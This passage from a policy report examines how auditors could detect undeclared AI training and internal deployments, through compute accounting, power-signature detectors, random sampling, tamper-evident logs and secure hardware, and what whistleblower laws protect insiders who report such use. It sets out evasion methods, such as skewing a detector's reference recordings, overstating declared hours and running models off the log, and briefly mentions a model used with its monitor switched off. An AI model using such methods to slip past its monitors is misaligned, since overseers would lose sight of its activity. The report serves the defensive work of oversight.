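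She also has to get the capacity right. If 10,000 of the accelerators arrived on 1 July, the year's capacity would be about 43 million hours lower, which is more than all the undeclared time in the example. Even operators with nothing to hide may keep records too coarse for this work. According to the University of Chicago's *Value Delivered*, a page about a research computing cluster, the cluster's job records show that a job used a graphics chip but not which model, so an hour on an old chip looks the same as an hour on a much faster new one.

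Outside evidence can roughly check the total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes how the group estimates OpenAI's chips from the company's annual power figures and the mix of chips that Nvidia sold each year. Such an estimate is too imprecise to reveal a 1% gap, but it might reveal that a large data centre is missing from the accounts. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing, so the cloud companies' bills are another record that it does not control.

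A company could hide the gap by overstating the hours that its declared jobs used. At the speeds assumed above, a training run of 10^25 operations takes 6.9 million hours. If the company claims 14 million, it has about 7 million left for undeclared jobs. Baker and colleagues suggest crediting a company only with the hours that an efficient run would need. But chips' utilisation varies from below 1% to around 90%, so a company that reports honestly but runs slow software could fail the test.

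Alternatively, the auditor could estimate the number of operations from the chips' power use and compare it with the declared number. But chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an operator declares a run of 10^25 operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. An auditor who ignored this repetition would suspect a second, hidden run. To check that declared jobs took place, the auditor could rerun parts of them and compare the results.

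Compute accounting works best for detecting large training runs. A run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, would take the developer in the example about 69 million accelerator-hours, or 8% of its annual total, which would be hard to miss through an error in estimating idle time. A hidden deployment can be far smaller. A model that fits on one server with eight accelerators uses about 70,000 accelerator-hours a year, less than 0.01% of the total and too little for any realistic reconciliation to reveal.

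The method isn't ready for routine use. In 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rated its feasibility as medium, with a timescale of under a year, which now looks optimistic. Brundage and colleagues call it technically challenging and expect auditors at the lower assurance levels to take most claims about computing on trust. In their scheme, only auditors at AAL-3 and above could detect a major undisclosed training run. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 if significant investment began soon.

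### Reading the power supply

The pattern of a chip's power use also depends on the work it does, so a meter outside the company's control might reveal work that doesn't match the declaration. Kimpson (2026) tested this on one Nvidia H200 chip in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. He clamped a sensor to the chip's power cable, recorded idle time and inference (running a trained model to produce answers), and fitted a detector that flags anything unlike those recordings. He then ran bursts of training between periods of declared inference. The detector caught all 188 bursts, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

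The detector's weak point is its reference recordings. In one trial, Kimpson fitted the detector to a single kind of declared work but set its alarm level using recordings that also included idle time. The alarm level rose so far that the detector missed all 188 bursts, with no sign that anything was wrong. An operator could cause a similar failure deliberately. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level, the detector missed every trace of one kind of hidden training. Running some training openly as a test would not have exposed the problem, because the detector still caught the openly run training.

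Clamping a sensor to every chip in a large data centre would be laborious. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for detecting training from the power use of a whole facility instead. Large training runs alternate between calculating and exchanging data about once a second, which produces a rhythm in the power supply. In simulations, the method found at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data. The most effective disguise tested hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of observation still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way. In small-scale tests, the disguise also required roughly two to four times as much computing for the same result, which would widen the gap in the company's accounts.

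Both preprints are encouraging, but one used a single chip with a small model and the other used no measurements from a real data centre. Other equipment with a similar rhythm can trigger the facility-level method. Both methods look for training hidden among inference, which is a more basic limitation for internal deployments because staff who use an undeclared model for their daily work are mostly running inference.

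### Random inspection

An inspector who can't check everything can still check a random sample. Suppose a fraction *f* of jobs are undeclared and she draws *n* of them independently. Each draw misses the undeclared jobs with probability 1 − *f*, so her chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1% of jobs are undeclared, a random sample of 100 jobs has a 63% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 299 has a 95% chance. These probabilities are nearly the same whether the company ran a hundred thousand jobs or a hundred million. If only 0.1% of jobs are undeclared, a 95% chance requires a sample of about 3,000.

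If the inspector draws jobs at random, a five-minute test is as likely to be picked as a three-month training run. She could instead pick a random accelerator at a random moment and ask what it was doing. In the earlier example, the 9.7 million unexplained hours are 1.1% of the total, so if all of them were spent on undeclared work, 269 checks would have a 95% chance of finding some of it. This works only if she can recognise undeclared work and the company cannot pause it when she arrives.

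The formula fails if she draws from the company's own list of declared jobs, because *f* is then zero and no number of draws would find an undeclared job. She needs to draw from a record that the company can't easily edit, such as power readings or the raw log of the software that assigns jobs to chips, and then look for each job on the declared list. Even this fails if a whole data centre is missing from her records, because she can't draw any of its jobs.

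The statistics of sampling are long established, and financial auditors use it routinely, but AI auditors mostly lack the right to sample a developer's raw records. Brundage and colleagues include random sampling of logs among the safeguards for the highest levels of assurance, and unannounced inspections at AAL-4. A company could agree to either now.

### What nuclear inspectors missed in Iraq

Nuclear inspectors have already had to deal with sites that states left off their declarations. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that the quantities are right. In Iraq, inspectors regularly visited the declared facilities at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, during the 1980s and reported nothing seriously wrong.

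After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the power to search anywhere in the country. They uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that the earlier inspectors did not routinely enter. Those earlier inspectors had checked what Iraq declared, and their agreement gave them few practical ways to look for anything else.

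In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which states can choose to accept. A state that does must declare more of its nuclear activities, including some that involve no nuclear material, such as making centrifuge parts. Inspectors can ask to visit places beyond the declared facilities, usually with 24 hours' notice, and can take swabs that reveal traces of uranium or plutonium. The protocol doesn't guarantee that they will find a well-hidden site.

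For a state with only the older kind of agreement, the IAEA concludes only that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful use. It extends this conclusion to *all* nuclear material only if the state has the protocol in force, and only after a wider assessment. AI auditors could adopt the same distinction, because a reader may assume that a check of the declared deployments covered every deployment.

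Large data centres are probably easier to find than small uranium enrichment sites, since they need a lot of electricity and specialised chips from a few suppliers. But a finished computing job leaves no trace comparable to the uranium dust that inspectors swab for at enrichment sites. If the company kept no record of the job, inspectors may be unable to reconstruct it.

### Tamper-evident logs and secure hardware

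A tamper-evident log makes later changes to its entries detectable. Each entry contains a hash of the one before it, so anyone who alters or deletes an old entry must also change every later one. If the company sends the newest hash to an outside auditor each hour, it can't rewrite last month's entries without the auditor noticing.

Such a log can't prove that the company recorded everything, or that an entry was true when the system wrote it. If an engineer runs a model on a server that isn't connected to the log, every hash will still be correct. Making each accelerator write an entry every few minutes, even when idle, would partly address this, because the auditor could notice missing entries from any machine they knew about. Programmers have used linked hashes for decades, but applying them across all of a developer's systems is a much larger job. Brundage and colleagues make it part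 of AAL-4, which they thought might be feasible in late 2027 at the earliest.

Secure hardware can make the entries more trustworthy. With secure boot, a chip runs only approved system software, which can sign its records with a key the chip's owner can't read. Confidential computing runs an agreed program on encrypted data and signs the result without revealing the data to the other party. An auditor could receive a signed statement that a particular chip ran a particular program, without seeing the model.

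*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a security processor to AI chips that would issue a receipt of this kind for each job. An auditor would add up the receipts and compare the sum with the data centre's total capacity. The processor could also confirm when a chip was idle or offline, which would remove the largest uncertainty in the worked example.

Receipts don't cover chips that don't issue them, including any at an undeclared site. A company might also switch the feature off or break its security. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could defeat current versions of confidential computing, and their approach would need random physical inspections for tampering. Brundage and colleagues go further at AAL-4, where inspectors would take sample chips apart.

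Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried confidential computing for evaluations, but only on small systems outside normal production. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts ranked confidential computing fourth among the most important areas of work in AI security, and protocols for auditing AI companies seventh. Some of its authors disclose that they work for companies that sell such services, but the ranking fits the other evidence that these tools need more development.

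### Confirming totals for classified work

A company could hide other work in its accounts by labelling it as classified. Suppose that 60 million of the 840 million declared hours in the example carry only the label "government". An auditor without a clearance couldn't check what those hours were used for.

A colleague with the right clearance could open the classified job records, add up the hours and tell her only whether they come to 60 million. If they came to 50 million, he could report 10 million unexplained hours without naming a customer, a model or a purpose. Brundage and colleagues expect audits at AAL-4 to need government involvement and perhaps security clearances, but a clearance would be useful much sooner for a modest task like this one.

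Models on an agency's own closed network need a separate count, because the accelerators they run on don't appear in the developer's total. The cleared auditor would compare the machines in the building with purchase records, meter their power, and match their working hours to the agency's list of uses. He could then publish the number of sites he visited and the percentage of hours he could explain. If the total hours would reveal the size of a programme, he could give that figure only to the congressional committees entitled to it.

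The agency could leave a special access programme off the list it gives the auditor. But the programme's machines would still take up space and use electricity, so an official would have to explain them or refuse to. The auditor could publish the number of refusals, as the nuclear safety board does. This check would miss machines in buildings the auditor didn't know about.

The owner of a secure site will also worry about the auditor's equipment. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing the IAEA's practice of having inspectors read their devices' logs on site, under the owner's supervision. The owner could also open a random sample of the devices to check that they do only what they are meant to do.

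The public would still have to trust the auditor's judgement. METR's review of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 is a commercial example of this problem. METR spent 11 weeks there and saw data on the company's computing and its unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

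A second cleared auditor from a different institution could repeat the count, which would make a miscount, whether by mistake or as a favour, less likely. The count would show only that the hours belong to programmes on a list that some oversight body can demand to see, not whether the classified use was lawful or whether the model worked.

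## Disclosure by employees and officials

An undeclared model on a single server uses too little computing power for an auditor to notice, but the engineers who maintain it know it is there. If one of them wants to report it, the law determines whom she can tell without risking her job or, if the work is classified, prison.

Employment contracts can also silence people. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes his case and an open letter that he and 12 other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed that June. The signatories complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but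 many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

### What California protects

SB 53 partly addresses that complaint. California's general whistleblower law already protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law, now including violations of SB 53, to a government agency or a superior. A smaller group, "covered employees", may also report a danger that involves no violation of law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines them as employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

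SB 53's definition of a "covered employee" could include only a few members of a safety team or everyone who works on information security. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a court may have to decide. The act doesn't protect outside evaluators or contractors, although developers often hire contractors to attack models in safety tests.

Suppose a safety researcher finds colleagues using a model with its monitor switched off, after the company told the state that it monitors every internal model. If the false statement is material, it violates the act, and any employee may report it. If the company had said nothing about monitoring, she could report the use only if she were a covered employee with reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. The act limits that term to mass casualties or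 very costly damage, so a use doesn't qualify just because the company left it out of its reports. LawAI points out that a cyberattack that a person tells the model to carry out doesn't qualify either, however large.

A covered employee may report such a danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own summaries, but an employee reporting a violation of law can go to any government agency. Neither law protects an employee for telling a journalist or an organisation like METR.

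Large developers must also provide an internal channel that covered employees can use anonymously. Every month, the company must update the person who made a report on the status of its investigation and any action it has taken. Every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused in a report. Anonymity may offer little protection if only five people know about the model. An employee who uses the channel in good faith may also be unprotected if the company identifies and punishes her, because protection requires "reasonable cause."

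An employee who sues must show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her even without the report. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, so a large developer has more to fear from the lawsuit.

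It is less clear what the attorney general would do with a report. He can sue over a violation, but LawAI finds no clear mandate for him to intervene over a danger that involves no violation. His office has announced it is hiring an AI expert, according to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*. From January 2027 he must publish anonymised information each year about the employee reports he has reviewed, which should give the first indication of whether anyone uses this route.

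### New York, Europe and the federal bill

An early version of New York's RAISE Act would have barred large developers from retaliating against employees who disclosed AI risks, according to Whistleblower Network News. The current article, as the New York State Senate lists it, has no section on employees, which the law firm Davis Polk describes as a notable difference from California's law. The omission matters less than it seems to because New York's general whistleblower law already covers contractors and lets people report substantial dangers to the public, even if only one person is at risk. Contractors may therefore have better protection in New York than in California.

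In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has applied to infringements of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants, as well as relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. Whistleblowers can report directly to a regulator, and can go public in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. Companies must normally give feedback within three months of acknowledging a report, which is slower than California's monthly updates.

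The EU Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, so the uncertainty over whether the AI Act covers internal models affects whistleblowers too. An engineer who reports the internal use of a model needs reasonable grounds to think that use is a breach, and those grounds may depend on a disputed reading of a recital. The directive also leaves national rules on classified information in place.

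The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced on 15 May 2025, would give American contractors more protection. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law, security weaknesses that could let foreigners steal AI technology, or a company's failure to deal with a specific danger, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). They could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own superiors. Anyone who suffered retaliation could get their job back and receive double their lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*.

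In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November. Like the Banks–Gillibrand bill, it will lapse on 3 January unless it becomes law first. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will then control both chambers. Grassley, a Republican, will lose his committee chairmanship, but the bill has supporters in both parties.

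### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation.

OpenAI says the three researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a 9 October statement in which OpenAI's research leaders said an internal investigation had found a serious breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. They said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that OpenAI does not dismiss people for doing so. They gave no details, saying employment matters are private.

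Balesni and Korbak believe OpenAI fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC (2026). Balesni says that in his exit call the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies ever sharing any (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, the researchers say he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

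Korbak, whose job included talking to METR, says OpenAI told him only verbally that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, and did not specify what he had said or when. In a post quoted in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026), he says he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, and that he believed these warnings were why he was fired. Wang warned that other staff could lose their jobs for raising concerns or working closely with outside safety groups.

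The two accounts may describe the same conversations, which OpenAI regards as mishandling and the researchers regard as their work. Comparing the company's rules with the messages would probably show whether the researchers broke the rules, but outsiders have neither. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the matter.

Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR. OpenAI did not end the relationship and signed a new agreement with METR in November, but this does little to explain why the researchers lost their jobs.

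SB 53 might help them in one respect. The act does not protect employees for talking to METR, which is not on its list of recipients. But Korbak also raised his monitoring concerns inside the company, and his job probably made him a covered employee. If he could show that he had reported a danger serious enough to be covered by the act, and that the report contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed him anyway. The lawsuit could also bring out evidence that neither side has published.

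The dismissals may discourage other staff from speaking even if OpenAI was right. Balesni says former colleagues told him they were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. An embedded evaluator depends on staff to volunteer information she hasn't asked for. A company could reduce this fear without giving up its secrets by putting in writing what staff may tell evaluators and having someone outside the management chain review any dismissal involving those conversations.

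### The "urgent concern" procedure

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most federal civil servants but excludes the intelligence agencies. A separate 1998 law lets those agencies' staff and contractors report an "urgent concern" to Congress. This includes a serious or flagrant problem, abuse or violation of law in an intelligence activity, or a false statement to Congress about such an activity, but not a disagreement about policy.

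Suppose an analyst learns on 1 March that her agency has told Congress it does not use a certain model to choose surveillance targets, when in fact it does.

1. She sends a complaint over a secure channel to her agency's inspector general or to the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, who covers all the intelligence agencies.
2. The inspector general has 14 days, until 15 March, to decide whether the complaint appears credible.
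3. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency or, for the community-wide office, to the Director of National Intelligence. That official has seven days, until 22 March, to forward it to the House and Senate intelligence committees, with any comments.
4. If the inspector general rejects the complaint or passes it on inaccurately, she may contact the committees herself. She must first give notice through the inspector general and follow the agency head's directions on how to do so securely.

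The inspector general must tell the complainant about each step within three days. She can't ask a court to review the decisions, and the third step depends on an official who may be responsible for the activity she is complaining about.

That step failed in 2019. On 12 August an intelligence official complained that President Trump had asked Ukraine's president on a phone call to investigate a political rival, Joe Biden. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent, and sent it to the acting director, Joseph Maguire, on 26 August. Maguire should have forwarded it within seven days. Instead he consulted the Justice Department, which concluded that the complaint was not an "urgent concern" because the president is not part of the intelligence community and the call was not an intelligence activity under the director's authority.

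The Justice Department's reading of the definition was defensible, but it let the executive branch overrule the inspector general on whether Congress would see a complaint about the president. About 70 inspectors general later objected that this reading would deter other whistleblowers. Atkinson could not send the complaint himself, but on 9 September he told the intelligence committees that it existed. The House committee issued a subpoena, the press reported the story, and Congress received the complaint on 25 September, more than three weeks late. The House impeached Trump that December, and the Senate acquitted him. Trump dismissed Atkinson in April 2020.

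Congress changed the law in 2022. The definition now covers intelligence activities across the federal government that concern national security, and inspectors general have the authority to decide whether a complaint is urgent. An agency head would find it harder to repeat Maguire's argument, though the procedure has no means of forcing an agency head to forward a complaint on time. The route is also still limited to intelligence activities, so someone who sees a military command misuse a model in an ordinary combat operation would normally go to the Pentagon's inspector general, where these deadlines don't apply.

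### Knowing too little to report

Secrecy divides the facts needed for a complaint among different people. A contractor's technician may see that a model answers a million queries a night but not be allowed to read them. The analyst who writes the queries has probably never seen the contract. The developer's lawyer knows what the contract forbids but not what the analyst is doing. All three could act in good faith without any of them realising that the use broke the contract.

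Someone outside a special access programme knows even less. She may notice only that one rack of accelerators is off limits and always busy. If she glimpses a query about an American, she can't tell whether a court approved it, because the order may be classified under the same programme. She could tell an inspector general where the machines are and when they run, but a complaint with so little detail might not pass the credibility review.

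An agency could put the contract's main limits on the model's login screen, with directions for reaching the inspector general. Classified limits could appear only on the classified network. This would cost almost nothing, and the people who see the queries would at least know what the developer had forbidden. The inspector general's staff, who can be briefed into more programmes than a technician can, could combine partial reports.

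### An engineer with a clearance

Suppose an engineer at an AI company holds a Top Secret clearance and maintains the company's model at one of the Pentagon's intelligence agencies. The company's contract forbids mass surveillance of Americans. While repairing a fault, she sees classified logs in which the model has summarised the movements of thousands of people in Ohio.

| Recipient | May she give the classified details? | Reason |
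|---|---|---|
| The agency's inspector general, or the intelligence community's | Yes, over a secure channel | The law names both as recipients |
| The intelligence committees | Yes, through the urgent-concern procedure | They may receive secrets, but she must follow the rules for contacting them |
| A company supervisor briefed into the same programme | Yes, in a secure room, if the supervisor's duties require it | The supervisor has both clearance and need-to-know |
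| The company's chief executive, if not briefed | No | Running the company confers no right to the secret |
| California's attorney general | No | State whistleblower law cannot authorise her to release federal secrets |
| An embedded evaluator or a journalist | No | Neither is an authorised recipient, and she could face prosecution |

Her lawyer also needs a clearance and the government's permission before hearing the details. With a security officer's approval, she might be able to tell the chief executive something unclassified, such as that the company should ask the agency to confirm that it is following the contract. Even that could be classified if the agency's use of the model is secret.

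A breach of contract is not automatically a violation of law, so an inspector general might treat her complaint as a commercial dispute if it cites only the contract. She would do better to report possible unlawful surveillance and offer the contract as supporting evidence. If the logs showed the agency using the model for a lawful military task that the contract forbids, she might not be able to use the urgent-concern route. She could tell the government official who manages the contract, if that person has been briefed, but that official works for the agency that broke the contract.

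SB 53 would probably not protect her. Surveillance does not fit its definition of catastrophic risk, which also excludes lawful federal activity, and the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. Two other laws might protect her. A federal law forbids reprisals against intelligence contractors' staff who report violations of law or abuses of authority to the proper recipients. California's general whistleblower law protects an employee who reasonably believes she is reporting a violation of a federal statute to a government agency.

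She could still lose her clearance, and therefore her job. Federal law forbids revoking a clearance in reprisal, but the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that the executive branch judges the merits of clearance decisions, so her appeal would stay mostly within that branch. If a committee followed up her complaint by questioning the company, President Trump's November 2026 order would also require the company to alert the agency and the White House. Few people can read those logs, so officials might guess who had complained.

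### Disclosure, leaks and one person's view

An insider can tell an inspector which of the thousands of servers in a building to examine. The insider may also know why a team chose that server, which logs rarely record.

The argument for keeping the routes narrow is that some mistakes cannot be undone. If the engineer in the example is wrong and goes to a newspaper, she could expose a lawful operation and endanger the people who supplied its information. If she is wrong in a complaint to an inspector general, she will usually waste only a few weeks of staff time. The risk of leaks is therefore a good reason to restrict who may receive secrets, but not to punish people who use the authorised channels. People who see a colleague dismissed after an authorised complaint may decide that a newspaper is safer, since a reporter can at least try to keep their names secret.

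Insiders can also misjudge what they see. The 2019 complainant admitted to not having witnessed most of the events in the complaint. The White House's record of the call supported the central claim, but someone had to obtain that record. An inspector general who receives a complaint about a model should likewise secure the logs before anyone can delete them. The inspector general should also ask which legal authority the unit was relying on, because the complainant may be right about the queries but wrong about the law.
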